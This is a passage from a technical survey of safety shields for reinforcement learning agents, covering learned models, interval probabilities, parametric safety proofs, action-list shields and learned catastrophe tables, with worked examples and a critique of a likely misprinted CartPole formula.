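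Suppose the designer builds the shield for a dry road, but the road is wet. The shield allows the state $x = 4$, $v = 4$, because full braking takes the car to 7, then 9, then 10, where it stops. A slip in any of those three moves sends it over the cliff. If each move has a 10% chance of a slip, the car goes over with probability $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$, even with full braking.

### Learning a model from experience alone

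In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) built a shield without being given a model of the environment. The designer supplies only the safety requirement. While the agent learns, a program records its actions and observations and builds a finite automaton that agrees with all of them. The program then constructs the shield by solving the same kind of safety game that Alshiekh and colleagues used, with the learned automaton in place of the designer's abstraction. It updates the automaton and the shield regularly during training.

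The raw record is a tree in which every sequence of events leads to its own state. A shield built on this tree could stop the agent from repeating a mistake only after exactly the same history. The program therefore merges states that seem to behave alike. In the water tank example, many different histories end with a nearly full tank and an open valve. If the program has merged them, the shield can apply what it learned from an overflow after one history to the others.

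The standard merging algorithm, RPNI, merges two states unless the data show that they differ. Early in training there is little data, so the algorithm merges too many states and often marks safe actions as unsafe. Waga and colleagues' version merges two states only if their behavior matches over a long stretch.

Their shield also allows any action it has no data about, since the agent could not explore otherwise. It therefore offers no protection at the start, and the agent has to make some mistakes before the shield can block similar ones. In the experiments, the shield significantly reduced undesired events during training and often improved the final controller. The researchers compared it with unshielded learning and with safe padding, an earlier method that learns an MDP and keeps the agent away from its risky areas but does not merge similar states. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues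 (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mention a similar method by Tappler and colleagues, which also learns automata and works in repeated rounds.

Learning an automaton requires a limited number of distinct observations, which rules out raw camera images. Goodall and Belardinelli's approximate model-based shielding instead uses a world model, a neural network that compresses each observation into a short internal description and predicts how that description will change. The shield uses the network to simulate possible futures and estimates the probability of a violation from them. The network has little basis for predicting violations until its training data include some. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues object that shields of this kind generally lack guarantees for a finite amount of data.

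Sampling also requires many simulations when the tolerated risk is small. To establish with 99% confidence that the chance of failure is below $\varepsilon$, a shield must simulate about $\ln(100)/\varepsilon$ futures without a failure. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, this is about 46,000 per check. Even then, the result applies to the learned model, which may differ from the real environment.

### Learning the motion around a known retreat

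Goodall's 2026 shield calculates the uncertainty directly instead of sampling. As in model predictive shielding, the designer supplies a backup policy and an invariant set. The agent learns the rest of the motion with Gaussian processes.

To test a proposed action, the shield predicts its result and then $N$ steps of the backup policy. It approximates the possible states at each step by a normal distribution and draws an ellipsoid around the likely ones. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies in the labelled safe set and the last one also lies in the invariant set. The variance reflects random noise and lack of data, so the ellipsoids are large where the agent has little experience, and the shield is more likely to intervene there. The backup policy is a linear function of the state, so the shield can calculate the ellipsoids with formulas instead of sampling. In one comparison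 over 100 steps, sampling 5,000 futures took 77 times as long.

The designer chooses a tolerance for each step, and the tolerances add up. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ per step over 1,000 steps gives a theoretical safety probability of at least 90%.

This bound assumes, among other things, that the Gaussian processes estimate their own errors correctly and that the predicted states are close to normally distributed. Goodall tested the second assumption with 5,000 samples per step. Most steps passed in the cart-and-pole task. In the tasks with obstacles, every step from the twelfth onward failed, though the deviations from normality were small.

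The ellipsoids are also too small, because their size is based on the normal distribution in one dimension. With four variables and a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, such an ellipsoid leaves out about 0.1% of the probability, a hundred times the tolerance. The error matters less when the safe set has only a few flat sides, since the chance of crossing any one of them is still within the tolerance.

At the end of training, the shielded agents had no violations in any of the ten tasks, with five runs for each. Constrained policy optimization was safe in 90% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task. Lagrangian PPO was never safe in four of the tasks, although it sometimes earned more reward than the shielded agents. In one obstacle task, it scored 34.2 and the shielded agent scored 22.9.

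The shielded agents committed violations early in training, while the Gaussian processes were still inaccurate. The algorithm also begins with a batch of random experience. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the agent knows least and most needs a shield. The method also requires considerable input from the designer. For example, Goodall used a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics to construct the backup policy for Hopper.

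### Learning the probabilities when the possible moves are known

Designers often know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate the probabilities before the agent starts learning, by trying every action in every state many times in a simulator. They then compute an interval for each probability.

On the icy path described earlier, three slips in a row take even the most careful robot from lane 3 into the lava. Suppose the designer doesn't know the slip probability and observes 10 slips in 100 trials. The usual 95% confidence interval for the slip probability is about 0.05 to 0.18. The best estimate of the risk of three slips in a row is 0.1%, but the interval allows a risk of up to 0.55%. With 1,000 slips in 10,000 trials, that upper limit falls to 0.12%. A model with many unknown probabilities needs a wider interval for each, so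 that all the intervals are likely to contain the true values at once.

Their shield uses the risk budget described earlier, but assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. If $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions that fit the intervals, the first condition on the budget becomes

$$
\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, q(s') \le q .
$$

If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the earlier induction still works, because the maximum covers them.

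Sampling can't show that a transition is impossible. After 100 trials without a slip, the 95% confidence interval still includes slip probabilities of up to 3.6%. The designer therefore has to supply either the list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for each transition that exists. With a known minimum, enough samples will very likely include every transition in the simulator.

The researchers tested both versions on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and *Pac-Man*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the required limit. Whenever the method produced a shield, the agent met the safety requirement, and its reward rose with the number of samples. A shield that treated the best single estimates as exact often earned more reward but frequently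 missed the requirement at small and moderate sample sizes.

Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes. An agent that fails in 5% of episodes would get through 15 without failing almost half the time, so the proof is better evidence that the robust shields are safe than any single measurement. But the guarantee applies to the real environment only if its probabilities match the simulator's.

Brorholt and colleagues consider a harder case, in which no simulator can start from an arbitrary state. All the data come from the agent's own runs, perhaps in the real world. The designer supplies the list of possible transitions, and the program re-estimates the probabilities and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability of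 staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest.

With intervals, the shield can assume either the worst or the best case. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. At first there are no data, so a robust shield treats almost every action as unsafe, whether it is known to be dangerous or has never been tried. If the shield blocks an untried action, the agent never collects the data that might show it to be safe.

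To solve this, the researchers let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. Because the agent sometimes ignores the shield, the method can't guarantee safety during training. In most of the environments, though, the agent committed about as many violations during training as it did with a shield computed from the true probabilities.

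The final policies varied more. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random, the default method produced unsafe episodes 8.3% of the time. The agent often visits the first acceptable route it finds, which narrows the intervals there. Less familiar routes then look more dangerous, even if they are safer, so the shield keeps the agent on the first one.

The horizon also had a large effect. In one environment, the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other gives more reward, but the agent may slip on it. In another environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The table gives the final reward and the share of unsafe episodes, averaged over 100 runs.

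| Horizon | Two roads: reward | Unsafe | Gravity well: reward | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

On the two roads, a shield with a horizon of 75 protected the agent no better than one with a horizon of 6. Near the gravity well, each increase in the horizon made the agent somewhat safer but somewhat reduced its reward. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of gravity-well episodes.

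### Learning a few numbers in a proved formula

An agent can stay safe throughout training if the designer knows the equations of motion except for the values of some quantities in them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. The driver commands an acceleration $u$, but the train's actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The strongest braking command is $-B$.

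The shield works with a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$ and an upper bound $\bar{\varphi}$. A train at position $x$ with speed $v$ can certainly stop in time if

$$
x + \frac{v^2}{2(\underline{\theta} B - \bar{\varphi})} \le e .
$$

The shield allows a command only if this will still hold after the next control step. Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s and $B$ is 1 m/s². With the cautious bounds $\underline{\theta} = 0.5$ and $\bar{\varphi} = 0.1$, the shield must reserve 500 meters for braking. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, it needs only 235 meters. The designer uses a computer proof assistant to prove once that the rule is safe for any correct bounds. Better bounds can only make the shield more permissive.

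Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The shield subtracts that chance from a safety budget for the whole run. If a sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the shield accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong bound, one measurement requires a margin of about 0.48, while the average of 25 requires about 0.10. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving, but the train remains as safe as before.

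A learned policy can decide when to spend the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must not see the measured values. Otherwise it could choose only the favorable ones, which would make the bounds too optimistic. For the same reason, the shield never uses a measurement in more than one control step. Feng and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the initial budget.

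They also apply the method to a track with an unknown slope. The designer supplies a limit on how quickly the slope can change, so a measurement taken elsewhere on the track bounds the slope at the current position, with a margin that grows with distance. Small batches of measurements worked better on irregular tracks with accurate sensors, while large batches worked better on smooth tracks with noisy sensors. An agent trained on many tracks learned to match the better fixed strategy in both cases.

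The table compares agents with no shield, with an adaptive shield and with a fixed-bound shield. Crash counts are average totals per training run, which lasted 80,000 steps in the first row and 400,000 in the others.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes, either shield | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 110.7 | 0 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
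| Train, irregular tracks | 102.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train, smooth tracks | 94.3 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot crossing a river | 325.7 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 987.0 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

In the river task, a robot must find a bridge at night, and it can see the bridge only when it is nearby and its lamp is on. The robot never learned to cross with the fixed shield, but with the adaptive shield it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

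Because the simulators satisfied the designers' assumptions, the gains in return are more informative than the absence of crashes. The gains show that a few measurements can recover most of the return lost to a cautious model, without any unsafe exploration. However, the designer has to supply much more than for the other learned models: equations, initial bounds, a description of the sensor noise, and a proof that may need an expert. Running the shield added at most 15% to the training time.

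### When the current state is uncertain

A shield that predicts perfectly can still fail if its estimate of the current state is wrong. When sensors show only part of the state, the shield can track every state consistent with past observations and actions, and allow an action only if it is acceptable in all of them. This requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities.

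A set of possible states can be unsafe even if every state in it is in the ordinary winning region. Suppose a robot in fog stands at one of two junctions that look the same. Going left at one junction leads into a pit, and so does going right at the other. The robot could stay safe if it knew which junction it was at, but if it must turn left or right now without knowing, neither turn is safe at both. A shield has to detect this danger before the robot reaches either junction, so the iteration that computes the winning region must run on sets of states. The car's 45 winning states alone form about 35 trillion sets. Many of these can never occur, but the growth explains why Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu split such problems into smaller models.

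Delayed observations create the same kind of uncertainty. If the car's position arrives one step late, the shield can calculate the current position exactly from the old one and the last action on a dry road, but not on the wet road. Suppose the last report from the wet road put the car at $x = 3$ with speed 2, and the car has since kept its speed. It is now at 5, or at 6 if it slipped. Keeping the same speed is safe from 5 but not from 6, so the shield has to make the car brake even if it didn't slip.

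Sensors can also be wrong. Suppose the car on the dry road is at $x = 7$ with speed 3, where it can just stop in time, and its position sensor may be off by one unit. If the sensor shows 8, the car could be at 7, 8 or 9. A shield that used this reading alone would find no safe action, because the car couldn't stop in time from 8 or 9. A shield that has tracked the possible positions since the start, and allowed only actions safe for all of them, can rule out 8 and 9.

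It is usually impossible to put a firm limit on the error of a neural network that interprets camera images. Statistical calibration can produce a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows only actions that are acceptable for every state in the set. As with the risk thresholds discussed earlier, the 95% applies to each step. If errors are independent, the chance that the set misses the true state at least once in 100 steps is over 99%. Many of those misses will be harmless because the chosen action is safe anyway. But errors often occur together, for instance in fog, and during a run of bad images the shield has no good image with which to correct the errors.

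## Shields defined by unsafe actions instead of safe states

A state-based shield must predict where an action leads, whether that prediction is exact, cautious or learned from data. Politowicz and colleagues propose a shield that makes no such prediction. The designer lists which actions are unsafe in which states, and the shield checks the agent's choice against that list. For a car close to the right edge of a road, the list might forbid steering right, and the shield would block that action without calculating where the car would go.

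They also argue that such a list fits how people think about safety. Driving near the edge of a road is dangerous, but the mistake is steering toward the edge, so they would reserve the word "unsafe" for actions. A list can also help after the agent has entered a bad state, because it can still forbid actions that would make things worse.

If $A_{\text{unp}}(s)$ is the list for state $s$, the shielded policy is

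$$
\pi_{\text{safe}}(s) =
\begin{cases}
\pi_{\text{shield}}(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \in A_{\text{unp}}(s) \\
\pi(s) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The successor state, which the state-based rule has to compute, doesn't appear in this formula.

### Permissible and non-permissible actions

The letters "unp" stand for "unsafe non-permissible". Mazumder, Liu and colleagues introduced permissibility in 2018 as a way to shorten training. An action is non-permissible in a state if it cannot lead to the best achievable return, so the agent loses nothing by never trying it. Any action not known to be non-permissible counts as permissible, so a designer can start with a short list of non-permissible actions.

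There are two types of permissibility function. A type 1 function $f_1(s,a,s')$ needs the next state, so it can evaluate an action only after the agent has taken it. For example, it might compare a car's distance from the center of the road before and after a turn. A type 2 function $f_2(s,a)$ needs only the current state and the action. Politowicz and colleagues use type 2 because a shield must evaluate an action before the agent takes it.

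To bring safety into this framework, they need every unsafe action to be non-permissible. They therefore assume that an unsafe action always ends the episode at once, with the lowest reward in the problem:

$$
R(s,a,\tau(s,a)) = r_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad \tau(s,a) \in S_F \qquad \text{for every } a \in A_{\text{unsafe}}(s),
$$

where $S_F$ is the set of final states. All transitions that are not failures earn more than $r_{\min}$. They conclude that an unsafe action can never be part of the best policy.

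That conclusion holds if, in addition, all other rewards are zero or positive and the agent has a safe alternative. The rewards in the three tasks that Politowicz and colleagues tested have this form. The conclusion can fail if other rewards are negative. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per second until it finishes a task that takes 100 seconds, and loses 2 points if it falls down the stairs, which ends the episode. The fall meets the assumption, but the robot loses only 2 points by falling immediately and 100 by doing the task, so the best policy is to fall.

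The shield blocks both kinds of action, $A_{\text{unp}}(s) = A_{\text{unsafe}}(s) \cup A_{\text{np}}(s)$, and the backup policy can choose any remaining action. Politowicz and colleagues limit their analysis to deterministic environments. They don't require a list for every state, because they expect the agent to generalize from the low rewards it receives for failures.

They say that their shields are correct and interfere minimally, but both claims need qualifying. A shield is correct only if its list contains every unsafe action, and they allow the list to be incomplete. The shield blocks the listed actions, but the agent learns to avoid unlisted unsafe actions from the low reward that follows them, which means that it learns from accidents.

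Minimal interference usually requires a shield to forbid only actions that could endanger safety. This shield also blocks actions that are safe but bad for the task. That can speed up learning, but a designer who misjudges the best policy may forbid some of its actions.

### Three experiments

Politowicz and colleagues tried the method with short lists on three simulated tasks, with five runs for each algorithm. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent earns 1 point per step, up to 200, while the pole stays within 12° of vertical and the cart stays on its track. In Lane Keeping, the agent steers a car around a track in a racing simulator and loses 200 points for leaving the road. In FlappyBird, it chooses when a bird flaps to guide the bird through gaps between pipes.

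| Task | What the list forbids | Backup action |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Pushing the cart away from the side to which the pole is tipping, once the tilt is over 3° and growing | The other push |
| Lane Keeping | Steering toward the nearer edge, once the car is more than halfway from the center to that edge | The same amount of steering in the opposite direction |
| FlappyBird | Flapping above the gap, and not flapping below it | The other choice |

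In CartPole, the shielded agent converged to the best policy in 200 episodes, while the same learning algorithm without a shield had not converged by 500. In Lane Keeping, the shielded agent needed 40 episodes, and the unshielded one struggled to find a solution. The gain was smaller in FlappyBird, where the shielded agent reached an average reward of 200 after 1,550 episodes and the unshielded one after 1,750. The difference still amounted to more than 20 hours of computing.

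The learning curves stop where each agent performed best. Politowicz and colleagues explain that a user can save the best policy and ignore what happens later, but the shortened curves don't show whether the performance lasted.

The results are better evidence for faster learning than for safety. The assumption about unsafe actions requires each forbidden action to end the episode by itself, but none of them does. A pole that has tipped 3° can tip another 9° before the episode ends, and the next push may still save it. A car two thirds of the way to the edge can steer a little closer and then turn back. The lists of forbidden actions contain sensible advice about how to do the task, which should speed up learning.

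The shield also didn't prevent failures during training. A CartPole episode falls short of full reward only when the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, and the shielded agent needed 200 episodes before it reliably earned full reward.

### The two state-based baselines

The experiments also included two state-based shields, neither of which matched the action list. One was a precomputed shield like that of Alshiekh and colleagues. The other followed the bounded-prescience shield of Giacobbe and colleagues and used a given model to simulate possible futures.

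| Task | Precomputed shield | Model-based shield |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Ahead of the action list at first, then overtaken; the pole soon fell in the test run | Learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy |
| Lane Keeping | Competitive, but often let the car drift close to the right edge | Much worse; the simulations found safe futures even when the car was almost off the road |
| FlappyBird | Took no unsafe actions but never learned to play | Learned fastest of all, but ended below both the action list and the unshielded agent |

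For Lane Keeping, the precomputed shield also had to work with five steering positions instead of a continuous range.

Politowicz and colleagues offer explanations that have little to do with the difference between states and actions. In CartPole, the requirement they gave the precomputed shield mentioned only the pole's angle, so the shield did not guard against the cart running off the track, which also ends the episode. Their own list ignored the cart's position too, so this gap alone doesn't explain why one agent did better than the other. The fallen pole is odder, because a correct shield with a requirement on the pole's angle would have kept the pole up. The requirement or the model behind this shield was probably too weak.

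More importantly, the agents credited rewards to different actions after an override. The agent with the precomputed shield credited the action it had proposed, while the agent with the action list credited the executed action. Of the two reward rules discussed earlier, only crediting the proposed action gives an agent no reason to stop making unsafe proposals. In Lane Keeping and FlappyBird, Politowicz and colleagues saw the agent with the precomputed shield use it as a "crutch". But a precomputed shield would also work with the other rule that Alshiekh and colleagues offered, or with a reward tied to the executed action, as Könighofer and colleagues recommend.

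The model-based results support the worry about models. Politowicz and colleagues report that the simulations did not signal danger when the agent was close to failure, so a shield that relies on such simulations lets dangerous actions through.

### Which push does the CartPole list forbid?

The paper gives the CartPole list both in words and as a formula. The formula forbids pushing left when the pole's angle $\theta < -3°$ and its angular velocity $\dot\theta < 0$, and forbids pushing right when $\theta > 3°$ and $\dot\theta > 0$. Whether this is the intended rule depends on whether a positive angle means the pole leans left or right.

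The task comes from OpenAI's Gym library. The documentation of its successor, the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, lists the two actions as pushing the cart left and pushing it right. The equations of motion are in a version of the task by Google (2020), where a positive angle means that the pole leans right and a positive force $F$ pushes the cart right:

$$
\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - \cos\theta\,\big(F + m\ell\dot\theta^2\sin\theta\big)/M}{\ell\,\big(\tfrac{4}{3} - m\cos^2\theta/M\big)} .
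$$

Here $m$ is the mass of the pole, $M$ the total mass and $\ell$ half the pole's length. The force has a minus sign, so pushing the cart right turns the pole left. In the same way, if a broom balanced on your hand starts falling to the right, you move your hand right to save it.

Suppose the pole leans 3° to the right and has just started to fall. With the library's values, pushing right gives an angular acceleration of about −13.8 radians per second squared, which brings the pole back. Pushing left gives about +15.4, which speeds up the fall. The printed formula forbids pushing right, so the backup policy pushes left. One step later the pole leans further and is still falling, so the shield pushes left again. The pole passes 12° within eight steps, or 0.16 seconds.

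This is the opposite of the definition in words, which forbids moving the cart away from the direction of tipping. The formulas for the other two tasks match their descriptions. Under the printed CartPole rule, an agent could survive only by never letting the pole fall outward past 3°. The agent's fast learning therefore suggests that the program used the correct rule and the formula is a misprint. But a designer who copied the formula would build a shield that makes the pole fall.

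The slip also matters to the argument for action lists, because to write even this two-line list, the designer has to predict which way the pole will turn. In a state-based shield, that prediction would be in the model, where an engineer could compare it with recorded motion. The label "pole within 12° of vertical" would be correct with either sign.

### From a safe set to a list and back

When the designer knows the possible successors of each action, a safe set converts directly into an action list. If $W$ is the winning region, the unsafe actions are

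$$
A_{\text{unsafe}}(s) = \{\, a : \text{Post}(s,a) \not\subseteq W \,\}.
$$

For the braking car on the dry road, the cliff lies beyond $x = 10$ and each action changes the speed by at most 1. The table gives the largest position at which each action is allowed.

| Current speed | Accelerate | Keep speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
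| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At speed 3, for example, the car may accelerate only at $x = 0$, keep its speed up to $x = 4$ and brake up to $x = 7$. Beyond 7, the list forbids all three actions because the car can no longer stop in time. (At speed 4 the car is already at its top speed, so accelerating has the same effect as keeping speed.)

While the car is driving, a shield with this table only reads the position and speed and looks up the action, so it needs no prediction. The designer has already done the prediction, because all the numbers come from the equation of motion, $x' = x + v'$, and from the iteration that found the winning region. If the road is wet and the car can slip one extra unit per move, the entries for speed 3 change so that the car may never accelerate, may keep its speed only up to $x = 1$ and may brake only up to $x = 5$. A designer cannot tell from the dry-road table that it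 assumes good grip.

The complete list of unsafe actions also determines the winning region. It leaves the car with no allowed action in ten of the 55 states on the road, and the other 45 are the winning region. So the list and the winning region contain the same information about safety, as long as the list is complete and correct. A shield that predicts the successor and checks it against $W$ blocks the same actions as a shield that looks them up in the list. With the same backup policy and reward rule, the two would train identical agents. The differences in Politowicz and colleagues' experiments must therefore come from what each shield blocked, what it substituted and what the agent recorded.

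Precomputed shields already work this way, because after the safety game is solved they only look up the allowed actions. The difference between predicting outcomes and looking up actions applies mainly to shields that simulate at run time.

The wider objection to state-based shields, that they need a model, also applies to action lists, because a list is itself a model of when each action is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues had already called such a model unavoidable. Politowicz and colleagues partly agree, saying that users must always supply some basic safety information, but they claim that a list takes less work.

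Defining a shield by unsafe actions sometimes requires less knowledge of the system's dynamics than defining it by safe states. To forbid steering toward a nearby edge, the designer only has to know which way the car turns, not how far. Other requirements are already about actions. In the water tank example, the valve must keep each setting for three seconds, and a shield can enforce this with a timer, without predicting the water level.

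However, simple rules of this kind tend to leave out relevant information. Suppose the rule for the cliff road is that a car past $x = 5$ may only brake. A car at $x = 5$ with speed 2 is not yet past 5, so it may accelerate, which takes it to $x = 8$ with speed 3. It then has to brake, but it still goes over the cliff two moves later. A rule based only on position either misses cases like this one or applies so early that the car can barely drive. The Lane Keeping list has the same weakness because it ignores the car's speed and heading.

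A complete list of unsafe actions can be much harder to write than a set of safe states, even though, as Politowicz and colleagues say, people may well find it natural to call actions unsafe. For a car in traffic, the state "two cars overlap" is easy to define, but it is difficult to list every turn of the wheel that eventually leads there. Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Rule-Based Shield*, point out that a formula for never reaching a collision state is simple to write, but checking which driving actions comply with it is computationally intractable.

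### Do shields protect for only one step?

Politowicz and colleagues write that their shielded agents still failed at first because "shields can only guarantee safety for a single step." A vehicle, for example, may turn too late to overcome its momentum. They say their own method, unlike earlier ones, accounts for this.

The statement is true of a shield that only checks whether the next state is labeled safe, but not of one based on the winning region. The induction proof showed that a winning-region shield protects the agent for as long as the model is correct. Alshiekh and colleagues call this planning ahead "the true power of synthesis".

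Action lists are more exposed to the problem because of the assumption that an unsafe action ends the episode at once. On the cliff road, 30 actions lead out of the winning region. After 22 of them, such as accelerating at $x = 3$ with speed 3, the car is still on the road but can't stop in time. These 22 actions don't end the episode at once, so they don't count as unsafe.

Those 22 actions are still non-permissible and belong on the list, since a car that is bound to go over the cliff cannot get the best return. But the designer has to find them, which takes the same lookahead as computing the winning region. If the designer misses them, the agent can learn to avoid them from its returns. This is how the method accounts for delayed danger, but it works only after the car has gone over the cliff, probably more than once.

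A list is also little help in a state where failure is unavoidable. At $x = 10$ with speed 3, every action sends the car over, so a correct list forbids them all and leaves the backup policy with nothing to choose from. In milder cases, such as a car that has left its lane without hitting anything, a list can steer the agent back. State-based shields can do something similar. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that when the agent is outside the winning region, the shield should switch to a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or allow only the least risky action.

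### Learning the list from catastrophes

If nobody can list the unsafe actions in advance, the agent can learn them by making mistakes. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* presents ShieldPPO, which adds an initially empty table of catastrophic state-action pairs to the learning algorithm PPO. Whenever an action turns out to be catastrophic, ShieldPPO stores it with the state in which the agent took it, and from then on blocks that action in that state. Other agents can use the same table, even for different tasks.

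The method makes three assumptions, which the researchers call strong. The environment must be discrete, so that states recur. The number of common catastrophic pairs must be small enough to store. After each action, the agent must find out whether that action was catastrophic.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because the action just before an accident is often not the one that caused it. The researchers describe a chain of states $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$ in which every action leads to the next state and $s_n$ is unsafe, so the mistake was entering $s_1$. They suggest that a simulator could run backward from an accident to find the action that made it unavoidable, or that experts could identify that action, as they already do for aircraft accidents.

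On the cliff road, an agent without such help would have to work backward from its own crashes. Suppose it marks a state as lost once it knows that every action there ends in a crash or in another lost state. To mark $x = 10$, $v = 3$ as lost, it has to go over the cliff three times from there, once for each action. It then needs two more crashes from $x = 7$, $v = 4$, where keeping speed and accelerating both end in a fall and braking leads to the state it has just marked. Only after these five crashes can it learn one useful entry, that accelerating at $x = 3$, $v = 3$ is a mistake. This procedure is the same iteration that computes the winning region, except that it uses crashes instead of a transition function.

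The researchers tested ShieldPPO on LavaGrid, a small map where an agent must walk to a goal. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava, which also ends the episode. About 94% of episodes have no lava. In the rest, lava covers some of the tiles, most often along the best route, and there are about $2 \times 10^{25}$ possible arrangements. The agent cannot see the lava and receives only a code for the current arrangement, so it cannot apply what it learned from one arrangement to another. The rarest arrangements all share a single code.

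ShieldPPO quickly found the best policy and was the only algorithm to do so in all five runs. Constrained policy optimization found a good but inferior one. Ordinary PPO mostly learned to stand still, probably because it kept repeating mistakes that each carried a 1,000-point penalty. An algorithm designed to avoid the worst outcomes hardly moved either, so it alone made fewer mistakes per step than ShieldPPO. Every algorithm except ShieldPPO repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes.

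Ten agents sharing a table found the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables, and they made fewer mistakes as a group. In another test, where the goal could be in any of three corners and lava was equally likely on every tile, ShieldPPO found the best policy after 30,000 steps on average, while all the other algorithms learned not to move.

LavaGrid suits a table unusually well because its states recur exactly, the simulator flags each mistake, and the design rules out the generalization that might have helped the other algorithms. The table can block a mistake only after someone has made it. A fleet of ten cars with a shared table has to make each mistake once, but may make it ten times if each car has its own table. The table prevents nothing when hazards are so rare that they never recur, and it gives no protection at the start, when the agent has the least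 experience.

The method stops working in continuous environments because an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. Shperberg and colleagues therefore replaced the stored pairs with rules. After a collision, an expert examines what the agent did and writes rules that forbid the mistake and all similar ones. After a rear-end collision, for example, the expert would write rules that prevent every rear-end collision. The rules must not forbid any safe action.

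They tested this on several driving tasks in a highway simulator. Fewer than thirty rules prevented every kind of collision the agent had experienced in training. The agent crashed less and earned more reward than the agents it was compared with, including ShieldPPO, a version of ShieldPPO for continuous environments, and two algorithms with cost limits. Shperberg and colleagues argue that writing a rule against one known type of accident is much easier than foreseeing every type, and that new types should quickly become rare.

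The expert still has to make predictions. To write a rule that prevents every rear-end collision and never blocks a safe action, the expert has to work out the gap a car needs at each speed, which depends on how hard the car can brake and what the driver ahead might do. The rule for the cliff road would be the table above. The accident gives the expert a reason to write that particular rule, so the expert can leave the rest of the environment unmodelled until something goes wrong there.
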